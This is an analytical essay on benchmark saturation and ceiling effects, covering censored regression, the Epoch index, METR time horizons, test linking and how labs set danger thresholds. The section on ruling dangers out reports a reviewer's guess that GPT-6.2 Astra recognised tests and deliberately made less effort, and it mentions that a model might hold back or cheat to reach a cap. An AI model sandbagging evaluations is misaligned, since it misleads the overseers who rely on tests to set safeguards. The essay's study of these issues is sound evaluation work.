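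OpenAI writes on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that "Astra saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score", and uses the same verb for the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and its 100% on ExploitBench. A specialist will understand that these tests can no longer show much improvement. Other readers may take "saturates" as praise, because the model is its subject and the sentence mentions no limit of the test.

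The verb also covers three quite different results. On FrontierMath, the model still failed 2.4% of the problems. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on a harness whose settings OpenAI changed. On ExploitBench, the perfect score did not carry over to newer vulnerabilities. OpenAI disclosed all of this on the same page, with the harness in a footnote, but someone who read only the opening paragraph would not know it.

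Some translations of OpenAI's page also lose the technical meaning of "saturates". The Japanese version says the scores reach the upper limit, which is close to that meaning. The Slovak version gives only the scores for FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, though it calls the 100% on ExploitBench the maximum. The Filipino version also gives only the scores, and puts ARC-AGI-3 at 99%. Slovak and Filipino readers therefore see a very high mathematics score with no indication that the test can no longer measure further improvement.

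Plain sentences would be easier to translate and harder to misread. For ExploitBench, OpenAI could have written: "Astra solved every task in ExploitBench, so this test cannot show how much more it can do. On 20 newer vulnerabilities, it scored 39.0%."

### When readers drop "at least"

The strongest practical objection to lower bounds is that readers turn them into ordinary numbers, and press coverage of Mythos Preview supports this objection. METR had estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". The Decoder kept that wording, the interval, and METR's reasons for not giving an exact figure. But the newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described tasks that would take skilled people "roughly 16 hours", although it kept METR's warning about noise. Marcus wrote that the figure was "up to sixteen hours now", which sounds like a maximum.

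The newsletter also changed the claim by describing the model as having completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours. A 50% time horizon is a prediction from a fitted curve, so a model can complete a few tasks of that length and still have a much shorter horizon.

Replacing bounds with point estimates would not solve the problem, because readers drop intervals too. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 was widely repeated even though its interval was very wide. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." If a reader will remember only one number, a lower bound has the advantage that the record supports it.

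A lower bound without its label can mislead readers by making a system look weaker than it may be. The lower limit of METR's interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours. If METR had published "at least 8.5 hours" as its headline and readers had dropped "at least", the model would have seemed weaker than Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. But the lower limit for Opus 4.6 was five hours, so comparing the two lower limits makes Mythos Preview look stronger. An evaluator who publishes a bound for a new model should therefore print the older model's bound next to it, calculated in the same way.

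Evaluators can also write the limit into the sentence where it is hard to remove. If an editor cuts "at least" from "at least 92.8%", the lower bound becomes an exact score. "The system passed every task, and the test had no harder ones" has no figure to mistake for the system's full ability. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, attributes frequent misreadings of METR's original chart to the complexity of its measures, which is a good reason to put this plain sentence in the headline and the bound directly below it.

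## Using ceiling results in comparisons, trends and safety decisions

Dropping "at least" from a ceiling result makes a reader misread that result. If an analyst then treats the number as exact in a trend or ranking, the mistake affects everything calculated from it, usually making strong systems look weaker than they are and progress look slower than it is.

### A capped trend

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of four hours in one quarter, and the horizon doubles every quarter after that. The task suite can't measure horizons above 16 hours, and an analyst records every horizon of 16 hours or more as exactly 16. The last column of the table shows the straight line that best fits the recorded values on a logarithmic scale.

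| Quarter | True horizon | Recorded horizon | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 2 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 3 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 10.6 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 16 hours | 14.9 hours |
| 5 | 64 hours | 16 hours | 21.1 hours |

The line rises by half a doubling per quarter, so the doubling time appears to be two quarters when it is really one. The line accounts for 78% of the variation in the recorded values, which would look respectable on a chart. Its forecast for the sixth quarter is 30 hours, but the true value will be 128. If the analyst also records the sixth quarter as 16 and refits the line, the apparent doubling time grows to 2.7 quarters.

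Deleting the capped quarters works here because the remaining values of 4 and 8 lie exactly on the true trend. Real measurements are noisy, so deleting capped results keeps only those that came out low. Suppose an evaluator tests many equally capable systems each quarter, and their measured horizons scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of half a doubling. When the true horizon is 16 hours, half the measurements fall below the cap, and their geometric mean is about 12 hours. When the true horizon is 32 hours, only 2% fall below it, and their geometric mean is about 14 hours. An analyst who deletes the capped results sees growth from 12 to 14 hours in a quarter when the true horizon doubled.

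### Censored regression

The standard remedy is censored regression, also called Tobit regression after the economist James Tobin, who proposed it in 1958. It looks for the trend that makes the whole record most probable, as ordinary regression does, but uses a different formula for capped scores. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Investigating Ceiling Effects in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, give the likelihood, which in slightly simplified notation is:

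$$L = \prod_{\text{measured}} \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{\sigma}\right) \times \prod_{\text{capped}} \left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu_i}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

Here *y*ᵢ is a recorded score, μᵢ is the trend's prediction for it, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *c* is the cap. φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. A measured score contributes the density at its exact value, so the trend has to pass close to it. A capped score contributes the probability of a value at or above the cap, so the trend can pass far above the score without penalty.

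In the example, with σ again equal to half a doubling, the three capped quarters have a 50%, 98% and nearly 100% chance of reaching 16 hours under the true trend, but only 12%, 42% and 79% under the line in the table. The line also misses the two measured values slightly. Altogether, the record is about 18 times as probable under the true trend as under the line.

The best Tobit estimate of the doubling time is 0.74 quarters, with a 95% likelihood interval from 0.4 to 1.7. The interval is wide because capped scores are evidence against a trend that is too flat but not against one that is too steep, so only the two measured quarters limit the steepness. The interval still excludes the ordinary fit's estimate of a two-quarter doubling time.

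Tobit regression relies on several assumptions:

- The trend has the same form above the cap as below it. If growth had slowed just as the systems reached the cap, so that the last three horizons were really 16, 20 and 24 hours, the record would be identical. The method would miss the slowdown.
- The noise has the distribution that the analyst chose. Wang and colleagues warn that estimates can be biased if the model assumes a normal distribution and the true scores follow another one.
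- The analyst knows the cap. On a school test it is the maximum score, but the limit of a task suite is partly a matter of judgement, so the analyst should set it before fitting the trend.
- Every capped score really is at or above the cap. If a system reached it by cheating, the tail probability pulls the trend upwards for no good reason.

### Ceilings in studies of learning

Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data for 200 people who each took a test five times. The average true score rose steadily from 7.5 to 12.5. They then replaced every score above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling and repeated the simulation 500 times.

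With a ceiling of 13, 43% of people were at the maximum on the last occasion, and ordinary analysis estimated the gain at 4.16 points. With a ceiling of 15, 18% were at the maximum, and the estimate was 4.75. The lower ceiling also produced false patterns. Progress seemed to slow over time, and people who started with high scores seemed to improve less. The estimated correlation between starting level and gain was −0.60, when the true correlation was zero. A standard test for choosing between a straight line and a curve favored the straight line in 95% of simulations without a ceiling and in none with a ceiling of 13.

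Tobit regression estimated the gain at 5.00 points under every ceiling, but this was a best case because the simulated scores met the method's assumptions. Excluding everyone who ever reached the ceiling made the estimated shape of progress more accurate. It also made the estimated starting level less accurate, because it removed many of the strongest people.

The same study reanalysed a memory experiment with 608 adults. Each person heard a list of 12 words four times and recalled as many as possible after each hearing. By the last trial, many of the younger adults were recalling all 12.

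| Age group | At the ceiling on the last trial | Average gain, ordinary analysis | Average gain, Tobit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–39 | 44% | 3.57 words | 4.30 words |
| 40–59 | 31% | 3.87 words | 4.25 words |
| 60–97 | 16% | 3.81 words | 3.96 words |

The youngest group ranks last in learning speed under ordinary analysis but first under Tobit regression. The difference between the youngest and oldest groups is only about 1.4 standard errors in either analysis, so the experiment doesn't establish which group learns faster. But the younger adults had run out of words to learn, and someone who ignored that ceiling could easily have concluded that they learn less from practice.

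Wang and colleagues advise caution once more than 20% of people get the maximum score on any occasion. They also suggest running both analyses and treating a large difference between the results as a warning. An analyst can do the same with a history of AI results if the data file marks which scores are capped.

### Comparing two systems near the ceiling

Two examinees who reach the ceiling have the same score and the same lower bound, but their abilities may be very different. A leaderboard should list them as "both at the ceiling", because "tied" suggests that they were compared and found equal.

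A comparison is easier when only one system has a perfect record. If both systems took the same tasks, every task on which their results differ favours the perfect one. An exact sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a result at least this one-sided. The two-sided probability is 6.3% if the results differ on five tasks and 3.1% if they differ on six, so the weaker system must fail at least six tasks for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, however many tasks the test has. On a 40-task test, for example, 35 out of 40 is not significantly worse than 40 out of 40.

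The ceiling also makes it harder to tell whether a change to a system helps. *SimGuide* (Shah, 2026) studied how an AI agent should receive information about its user's preferences. The same person may want the cheapest flight for a family trip and the most punctual one for work, so the agent needs to know which preferences apply. Shah gave three models, including GPT-4o, 47 planning tasks for nine invented users. GPT-4o also scored every plan from 0 to 1 for how well it respected the user's preferences.

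Shah's main format had separate profiles for areas such as work and family, and a rule for resolving conflicts. Shah compared it with five alternatives. For each comparison, Shah calculated the smallest difference the test would detect 80% of the time, and counted the comparison as resolved only if the observed difference was larger.

| Model | Tasks with a perfect score in the main format | Comparisons resolved | Gain from adding worked examples | Smallest detectable gain |
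|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 47 | 5 of 5 | 0.094 | 0.078 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 47 | 3 of 5 | 0.029 | 0.047 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 of 47 | 2 of 5 | 0.002 | 0.017 |

The worked examples of how the user had applied a preference in the past clearly helped the weakest model. Shah calls the effect on the other two models "unresolved" rather than absent. An earlier version of the study reported a benefit for every model, but that result did not hold in a corrected analysis.

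Claude's detection threshold is only 0.017 because most of its scores are 1.0 and hardly vary. A perfect score has a standard error of zero for the same reason. The small threshold is therefore not evidence of high precision, and Shah considers the number of tasks at the ceiling more informative for this model.

The ceiling is not the only cause of the decline from five to three to two. Claude attempted each task once, while the other models attempted each task five times, so Claude's results contain more random variation. One of Claude's comparisons also had a difference exactly at the threshold, and counting it as resolved would change the two to three. A stronger model may also need the examples less, even on harder tasks. Shah pooled all three models' results and found an average gain of 0.061 on tasks with more room for improvement and 0.022 on the rest. Much of the first group probably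 comes from the weakest model, so the difference does little to show whether the decline reflects the ceiling or less need for examples.

Shah estimates that detecting an effect as small as GPT-4o's would take about 130 tasks, but recommends harder tasks over more of the same.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index uses saturated tests

Analysts can avoid relying on one test's range by putting many tests on one scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does with 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. If the same models do well on one and badly on another, the second is harder. Analysts can then place a new model on the scale without testing it on every benchmark.

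The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is an item response model that treats a whole benchmark as one item:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A steep benchmark separates models well, but only over a narrow range. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of about 145, but to raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

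A saturated benchmark adds little information about the strongest models. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the ECI. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4, and a score of 99% implies 184 ± 19. In an average weighted by precision, the 95% score would count for about one twenty-eighth as much as the 50% score. The post warns against taking the exact values seriously, because the simplified version assumes equal noise at every score, while actual scores vary less near the top.

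The saturated benchmark is still useful for weaker models, and dropping it would make old and new results harder to compare.

Epoch AI's formula can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch changes such scores to 99.9% and treats them as ordinary measurements rather than as censored. The effect depends on how noisy the benchmark is. At a typical noise setting of 0.1, a perfect score on ARC-AGI, taken alone, best fits a model about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. A model ten points stronger fits only about 30% as well, but would fit at least as well if the score were treated as censored. The effect on published values is probably small for models with many mid-range scores, because those scores provide most of the information.

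Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means the index can also fail to measure very capable models. A model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would get no ECI until it was tested on harder ones.

### Whether the units are equal

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to forecast capabilities and to detect sudden accelerations. Both uses depend on the size of the steps between models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, so claims about the size or speed of progress depend on the analyst's choice of scale.

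Lewis objects to the curve that the ECI uses to convert scores into capability. Epoch AI assumes a logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis says that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well. Without an assumed curve shape, the scores determine only the order of the models.

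Time horizons have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that equal steps in hours are equal steps in capability. METR's 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 1.3 doublings.

Both measures show faster progress from 2024, so they also appear to corroborate each other, but Lewis suggests that they may share a distortion. Many newer benchmarks test reasoning, which newer models are particularly good at, and these benchmarks separate models more sharply. Benchmarks released from 2024 on had slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

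The objection holds for claims such as "this model was twice as big an advance as the last one". It weakens broader comparisons less, and Lewis himself expects a different curve to change the fine detail of the ECI more than its general course. A claim about hours can also be true of a particular set of tasks: models' time horizons on those tasks can double every quarter whether or not capability in general doubles too. Similarly, a Tobit trend can be accurate on the scale the analyst chose, though it is straight only on that scale.

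A decision about whether a system has passed a certain level needs only the order, so it doesn't require equal units.

### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

AI developers set danger thresholds, levels of ability at which their policies call for stronger safeguards. A lower bound above the threshold shows that a system has passed it, but a system whose lower bound is below the threshold may have passed it too, because its true ability may be far above the bound. To rule out a danger, developers need an upper bound, which requires tasks that the system fails.

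Suppose the threshold is an ability of 5 on a Rasch scale, and consider four possible results:

| Result | 95% bound (one-sided) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 at difficulty 3 | At least 5.55 | Past the threshold |
| 40 of 40 at difficulty 0 | At least 2.55 | Not settled |
| 2 of 20 at difficulty 5, with strong elicitation | At most 4.07 | Below the threshold |
| 2 of 20 at difficulty 5, and the system may have held back | No upper bound | Not settled |

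Elicitation matters more for ruling out, because poor tools or deliberate underperformance leave a lower bound valid but can make an upper bound wrong.

The tasks must also match the danger. Many automated tests cover only part of a dangerous ability because developers designed them to give early reassurance. If a system can't do even these tasks, it surely can't do the whole job. When a system solves them all, the developer loses that reassurance but has not shown that the system can do the whole job.

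#### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic was in this position in February 2026. Its policy sets numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL), with stricter safeguards at each level. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), stated that the model had saturated most of the automated tests, so they "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy".

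The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that the model, with an experimental scaffold, achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task, well past the 300-fold mark that the card associates with about 40 hours of expert work. This is good evidence that the model can do that kind of optimization but weak evidence that it can do a researcher's whole job, so Anthropic described the situation as a "gray zone".

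Anthropic argued that the model could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of it automating any kind of research and development was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic based this conclusion primarily on survey answers from 16 of its employees.

The one advantage of a survey over a saturated test is that employees see the model fail at long, untidy work, and an upper bound needs evidence of failures. But 16 people are a small sample. Even if all 16 had said the model could not do the job and were a random sample of qualified judges, up to 17% of such judges might disagree. The 16 also all worked at the company that wanted to release the model, and may have shared blind spots.

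For its review, METR drew on its own time horizon estimates for several Claude models, early results from a test called MirrorCode, and impressions from public use. None of these settles the question alone, but they are unlikely to share all the weaknesses of an internal survey.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed that Anthropic could release the model with ASL-3 safeguards, but objected that "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions" had replaced formal tests. In the second part of his review, he added that the process was not on track to give the right answer reliably for Opus 5. These judgements are compatible because a loose method can give the right answer when a model is well below the threshold, yet fail when the next model is closer to it.

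#### Later models from Anthropic

Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy the same month. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low, but this took judgement because the model had saturated many of the concrete tests. Anthropic could still rule a danger in, finding that the model had probably crossed a threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons because the model could give specific, actionable information.

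Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The argument is that if the stronger model is acceptably safe, a weaker one with the same safeguards should be too.

This is a reasonable way to get an upper bound without an absolute scale if two conditions hold. At least some of the tests must still separate the two models, because a tie at the ceiling doesn't show which is stronger. The conclusion about the stronger model must also be right, because any mistake in it carries over to every later comparison.

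#### OpenAI's GPT-6 models

OpenAI reached the opposite decision about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out the company's policy, under which a model reaches the Critical level in computer security if it meets either of two conditions. One is finding unknown vulnerabilities in many well-defended critical systems, and building working attacks on them, without human help. The other is planning and carrying out a novel attack from start to finish, given only a general goal.

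Because either condition is enough, OpenAI needed evidence of only one to conclude that the danger was present, but would have needed upper bounds on both to rule it out. OpenAI (2026) states in the system card that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level.

Low scores may not rule out a danger either. In his review of GPT-6.2 Astra's system card, Mowshowitz reports that the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on high-level biology tests. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model recognised the tests and made less effort. Different tests can also disagree for ordinary reasons, but as long as his explanation is plausible, the lower scores are weak evidence that the model's biological abilities have stopped growing.

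### The cost of precaution and the cost of a missed threshold

When the tests can't settle whether a system has passed a threshold, the developer still has to decide what to do. Let *p* be the probability that the system is past the threshold, *C* the cost of extra safeguards, and *H* the harm that the safeguards would prevent if the system is past it. The safeguards are worth their cost when:

$$p \times H > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

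Safeguards are justified when the probability of harm is above 2% if the harm would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards, or above 20% if it would cost only five times as much.

A perfect score on an easy test barely changes *p*. Suppose a developer initially estimates *p* at 5%, and any system past the threshold would saturate the test. If 90% of systems below the threshold would saturate it too, a perfect score raises the estimate only to 5.5%. On a harder test that only 10% of them would saturate, a perfect score would raise it to 34%. On either test, a clear failure would have reduced the estimate to almost zero. After a perfect score on the easy test, the developer still has roughly the original estimate, which has to come from other evidence, such as the abilities of earlier models and experience of using the new one.

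Extra safeguards have drawbacks. According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI planned to give only a small, separately approved group access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer security requests. This restriction makes attacks harder, but it also keeps the tool from people outside the group who defend hospitals or write open-source software. Delaying a release has similar drawbacks. For the most severe dangers, the possible harm is so much larger that even a small probability of it can justify these drawbacks, but a developer who relies on this argument should state the probability and the harm it has in mind.

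A developer pays much of the cost of safeguards, while most of the harm from a missed threshold would fall on other people. Its estimate of *C*/*H* is therefore likely to be too high, even if everyone is honest. This is a good reason for outsiders to review the decision, and for the developer to publish the evidence that replaced the saturated tests.

When a model saturates a test, the developer should add safeguards in proportion to the remaining doubt and say in advance which result on a harder test would let it remove them. This also gives the developer a reason to build that test. Saturation alone should not trigger the strictest safeguards, because an old test stays saturated and every later model of similar strength would trigger them too, including models that other evidence shows to be harmless.

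## Measuring above the old ceiling

A tester can replace a lower bound with an ordinary estimate by adding items that the examinee sometimes fails. The difficulties of the new and old items must be on the same scale, or testers can't compare the new results with earlier results or with a threshold set on the old scale. When harder items are too slow or expensive to build, testers can try to get more information from the items they already have.

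### Linking harder items to the old scale

Testing programmes usually link two tests through shared items, called anchors. Under the Rasch model, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose anchors from the old test that cover a range of difficulties, including the hardest, and leave them unchanged.
2. Give the anchors and the new, harder items to a group of examinees. Some of the group must fail some anchors, and some must solve some of the new items.
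3. Estimate the difficulties of all these items from the group's answers. The zero point of the resulting scale is arbitrary.
4. Subtract the anchors' average difficulty on the new scale from their average on the old scale, and add the result to every new difficulty.
5. Compare each anchor's shifted difficulty with its old one. If one of them has moved a long way, drop it and repeat step 4.
6. Score the examinees who had reached the old ceiling, using the old and new items together.

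Suppose four anchors have difficulties of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 on the old scale and −1.1, −0.4, 0.0 and 0.5 on the scale from the new run. The averages are 1.75 and −0.25, so the tester adds 2.0 to every new difficulty. This puts the anchors at 0.9, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5, close to their old values. A harder item at 2.0 on the new scale is at 4.0 on the old one.

An examinee who answers all 50 items of the example pool correctly has a lower bound of 3.59 and no finite maximum likelihood estimate. If they then solve six of ten linked items of difficulty 4, the estimate is 4.8, with a standard error of 0.58. If they solve all ten, they still have no finite estimate, but the lower bound rises to 5.3.

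A leaked anchor can bias the link. If the hardest of the four anchors has leaked, the new run might put it at −1.5 instead of 0.5. The tester would then add 2.5 instead of 2.0, so every new item would look half a unit harder than it is, and anyone scored on the new items would look half a unit more able. Dropping that anchor in step 5 brings the shift back to 2.0. If most of the anchors have leaked, step 5 won't reveal the problem, because their shifts will be similar. A new scaffold that helps AI systems more with the anchors than with the new items has the same effect as a leak.

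Sound anchors still leave some random error. If each anchor's difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 in both runs, the shift has a standard error of 0.21 with four anchors and 0.11 with 16. The error is the same for every new item, so adding new items doesn't reduce it. It also accumulates when a programme links several tests in sequence. After four links with four anchors each, the standard error of the total shift is 0.42.

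For AI systems, the anchors are often too easy. A model that solves every anchor provides almost no information about how the anchors and new items compare in difficulty, so older models have to take the new items as well. If the old models fail all the new items and the new models solve all the anchors, the results fit any difficulty gap between the two sets. Testers can avoid this by including items of intermediate difficulty that both groups sometimes fail.

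Harder items may also require a different ability. If longer word problems are used to make an arithmetic test harder, the new items partly measure reading. Good agreement among the anchors would not reveal this, because the anchors are all old items. A better check is whether examinees who do better on the old items than others at their overall level also do better on the new ones.

### Children who take tests made for older students

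Gifted children often answer nearly everything correctly on tests for their own grade. In above-level testing, they take a test made for older students instead. Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, made the method well known through a talent search in March 1972. 396 strong seventh- and eighth-graders took the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam that most students take several years later. Their scores spread over several hundred points. The best seventh-grader scored 740 out of 800 and the best eighth-grader 790. The SAT could therefore separate children who looked alike on school tests, although the top score was close to the SAT's own ceiling.

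Studies that followed such children for several decades suggest that the differences in their scores were real. Among those in the top 1% for their age, the quarter with the highest SAT mathematics scores later earned more doctorates in science and technology, and more patents, than the quarter with the lowest. Score differences due only to luck would not have predicted these outcomes, though ambition and family background may explain part of the gap.

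The same high score can mean different things for a child and an older student. A 17-year-old may solve an algebra problem with a method from class, while a 12-year-old who has never had that class must work it out. The child may be better at reasoning than the older student but know less mathematics. A school that wants to place the child in a higher grade needs to check both reasoning and mathematical knowledge.

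An adaptive test can do something similar in one sitting if its pool includes items from other grades. Since 2015, US federal law has explicitly allowed states to use such out-of-level items, provided the test still measures performance against the standards for the student's own grade. If an examinee answers all the items in the 50-item example pool plus ten more of difficulty 4, the standard error falls from 0.75 to 0.48 at an ability of 4, and from 1.17 to 0.61 at an ability of 5. It hardly changes at an ability of 0, so an adaptive test should give these items only to students who have done well on the rest. A third-grader may miss a fifth-grade item only because they haven't been taught the material, so missed items need careful interpretation.

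### METR's longer tasks of November 2026

METR can place a new task on its scale once it knows how long people take to do it, so the scale does not need anchors in the same way. In its February progress report, METR wrote that it "must build and incorporate much longer tasks." Kinniment and colleagues published the update with these tasks on 20 November 2026.

According to Newsroom America, the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. One likely reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. It works well in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. It is unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries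 over to these other tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Tasks that depend on judgement are harder to score, and scoring errors can create a ceiling. Suppose experts mark each of 100 arguments as sound or unsound, and their verdict is correct for 85 of them. A model that judged every argument correctly would score 85% against these verdicts. A tester can estimate this limit by having a second group of experts judge the same arguments. Models still did worse than people on METR's test of scoring philosophical arguments, so the test could show a weakness even if its ceiling was uncertain.

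#### Whether the longer tasks fit the old scale

One way to check whether long tasks belong on the same scale is to fit the curve to the old tasks and see how well it predicts results on the new ones. METR's earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a success rate of about 22% on 100-hour tasks, or four or five successes in 20. If the model solved 12 of 20, either the old curve fell too steeply or the new tasks were easier for AI systems than their length suggested.

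Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time for tasks longer than 30 minutes. This offers some support for the scale and makes it reasonable to place longer tasks on it, but the tasks in his data took people at most about 30 hours. The relation could be different for a project of several weeks, where a person has to revise plans and remember earlier decisions.

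The human times themselves are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty through to the time horizons:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on time horizons |
|---|---|
| Include random uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Take people's failed attempts into account | 28–47% longer |
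| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |

The last change would turn a 16-hour horizon into anywhere from 7 to 37 hours, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor changes every horizon equally and does not affect the growth between them. The analysis is a blog post whose author used AI to write nearly all the code, so it deserves some caution, but the code is public.

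An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. One possible cause, which ErnestScribbler could not test for, is that METR used stronger people for harder tasks. Suppose the best model's true horizon rises from one hour to 64 hours in 24 months, which is six doublings of four months each. If the people who timed the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the short ones, METR would record the last horizon as 32 hours. It would count only five doublings and report a doubling time of 4.8 months. Adding longer tasks therefore makes it more important to have the same people, or people of known similar skill, work on tasks of different lengths.

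### The cost of timing people on long tasks

Timing people on longer tasks quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a tester wants 30 tasks of 40 hours each and pays three people $150 an hour to complete every task, for a total of $540,000. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original chart. At that pace, the tester would need tasks eight times as long after one year, at a cost of $4.3 million, and 64 times as long after two years, at a cost of about $35 million. The tester also has to pay for attempts that people fail or abandon.

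More funding would not remove the delay, because a 1,000-hour task takes one person about six months of full-time work. If models' time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold in that time and may exceed 1,000 hours before the first person finishes the task.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher suspects that METR's evaluation team might struggle to create new software tasks that are similar to the old ones but long enough to measure the true horizons of AI agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. Only the five it never solved could still show the limit of what it could sometimes do.

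The same post cites much larger projects that AI agents have completed, though imperfectly, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler and porting a large game. These would take a person weeks or months. Such projects are easier to use as tests because a specification often exists already, and programs to check the result may too. They are also unusually favourable to AI systems. Many compilers are public, so a model may have seen their code in training, and few jobs come with such precise specifications. A completed compiler is good evidence of ability at well-specified programming, but one project isn't enough to estimate a success rate for tasks of that length.

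Testers can reduce the cost by asking experts to estimate task lengths and timing people on only a few tasks as a check. They can also test the parts of a long task separately. If the parts were independent, a model with an 87% chance of completing each of five eight-hour parts would complete all five about half the time. The parts of a real project aren't independent, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, or the model can find it later and repair it. The product of the separate rates could therefore be too high or too low, and testers would need to run some complete long tasks to find out which.

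### Comparing how models solve items they all get right

Two models may solve the same task very differently. One might go straight to the fault in a program, while another tries ten repairs before one works. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AISI and several other institutions tested whether such differences can predict ability on harder items.

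The team recreated past saturation using models whose later results it already knew. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and counted an item as saturated for one group if the three strongest models in the previous group had all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts in which a new model had solved a saturated item, so they could not infer the model's ability from whether its answer was right. The team then compared each prediction with the model's measured ability on the harder items. It kept item difficulties fixed across periods so that abilities stayed on one scale.

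The method that worked best was pairwise judging, in which a language model compared the transcripts of two models. The team converted these comparisons into ability estimates using seven or eight older models of known ability. The main test covered 16 newer models, from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, programming and computer security.

| Method | Mean squared error | 95% interval |
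|---|---|---|
| Average ability of the older models | About 1.4 | Not given |
| Separate score for each transcript | 1.01 | 0.67 to 1.35 |
| Numerical summary of each transcript's text | 1.01 | 0.61 to 1.41 |
| Simple features, such as length | 0.86 | 0.52 to 1.21 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.34 |

Pairwise judging reduced the error by a factor of 5.3 compared with the first row. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a Rasch item, overestimating its ability by 0.5 would raise the predicted chance to 62%, and overestimating it by 1.2 would raise it to 77%. In the team's main statistical test, which also penalised unstable predictions, only pairwise judging did significantly better than the average.

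The comparison in the first row is weak because it gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, although new models are usually better. Adding the usual half-year's improvement to that average might have produced much better forecasts without any transcripts. The experiment is good evidence that transcripts contain information about ability, but the factor of 5.3 probably exaggerates how much they would add to an informed forecast.

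The judges need to see how the model reasoned. When the team removed the written reasoning, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in programming, from 0.20 to 0.75 in security and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. The increase in mathematics was not significant. Removing the model's use of tools raised the error in security from 0.20 to 0.79 but made no difference in programming. Many companies do not release their models' full reasoning, so the main experiments relied mostly on open-weight models. Outside testers may therefore be unable to apply the method to the strongest commercial models.

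The results were also unstable over time. Pairwise judging failed to beat the average in four of ten earlier and recent tests on mathematics and science. One of the four was mathematics in early 2026, which was part of the main test, so the good overall average hides a failure in one subject. In early 2025, judges that relied on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The older models had given the judges no examples of this approach.

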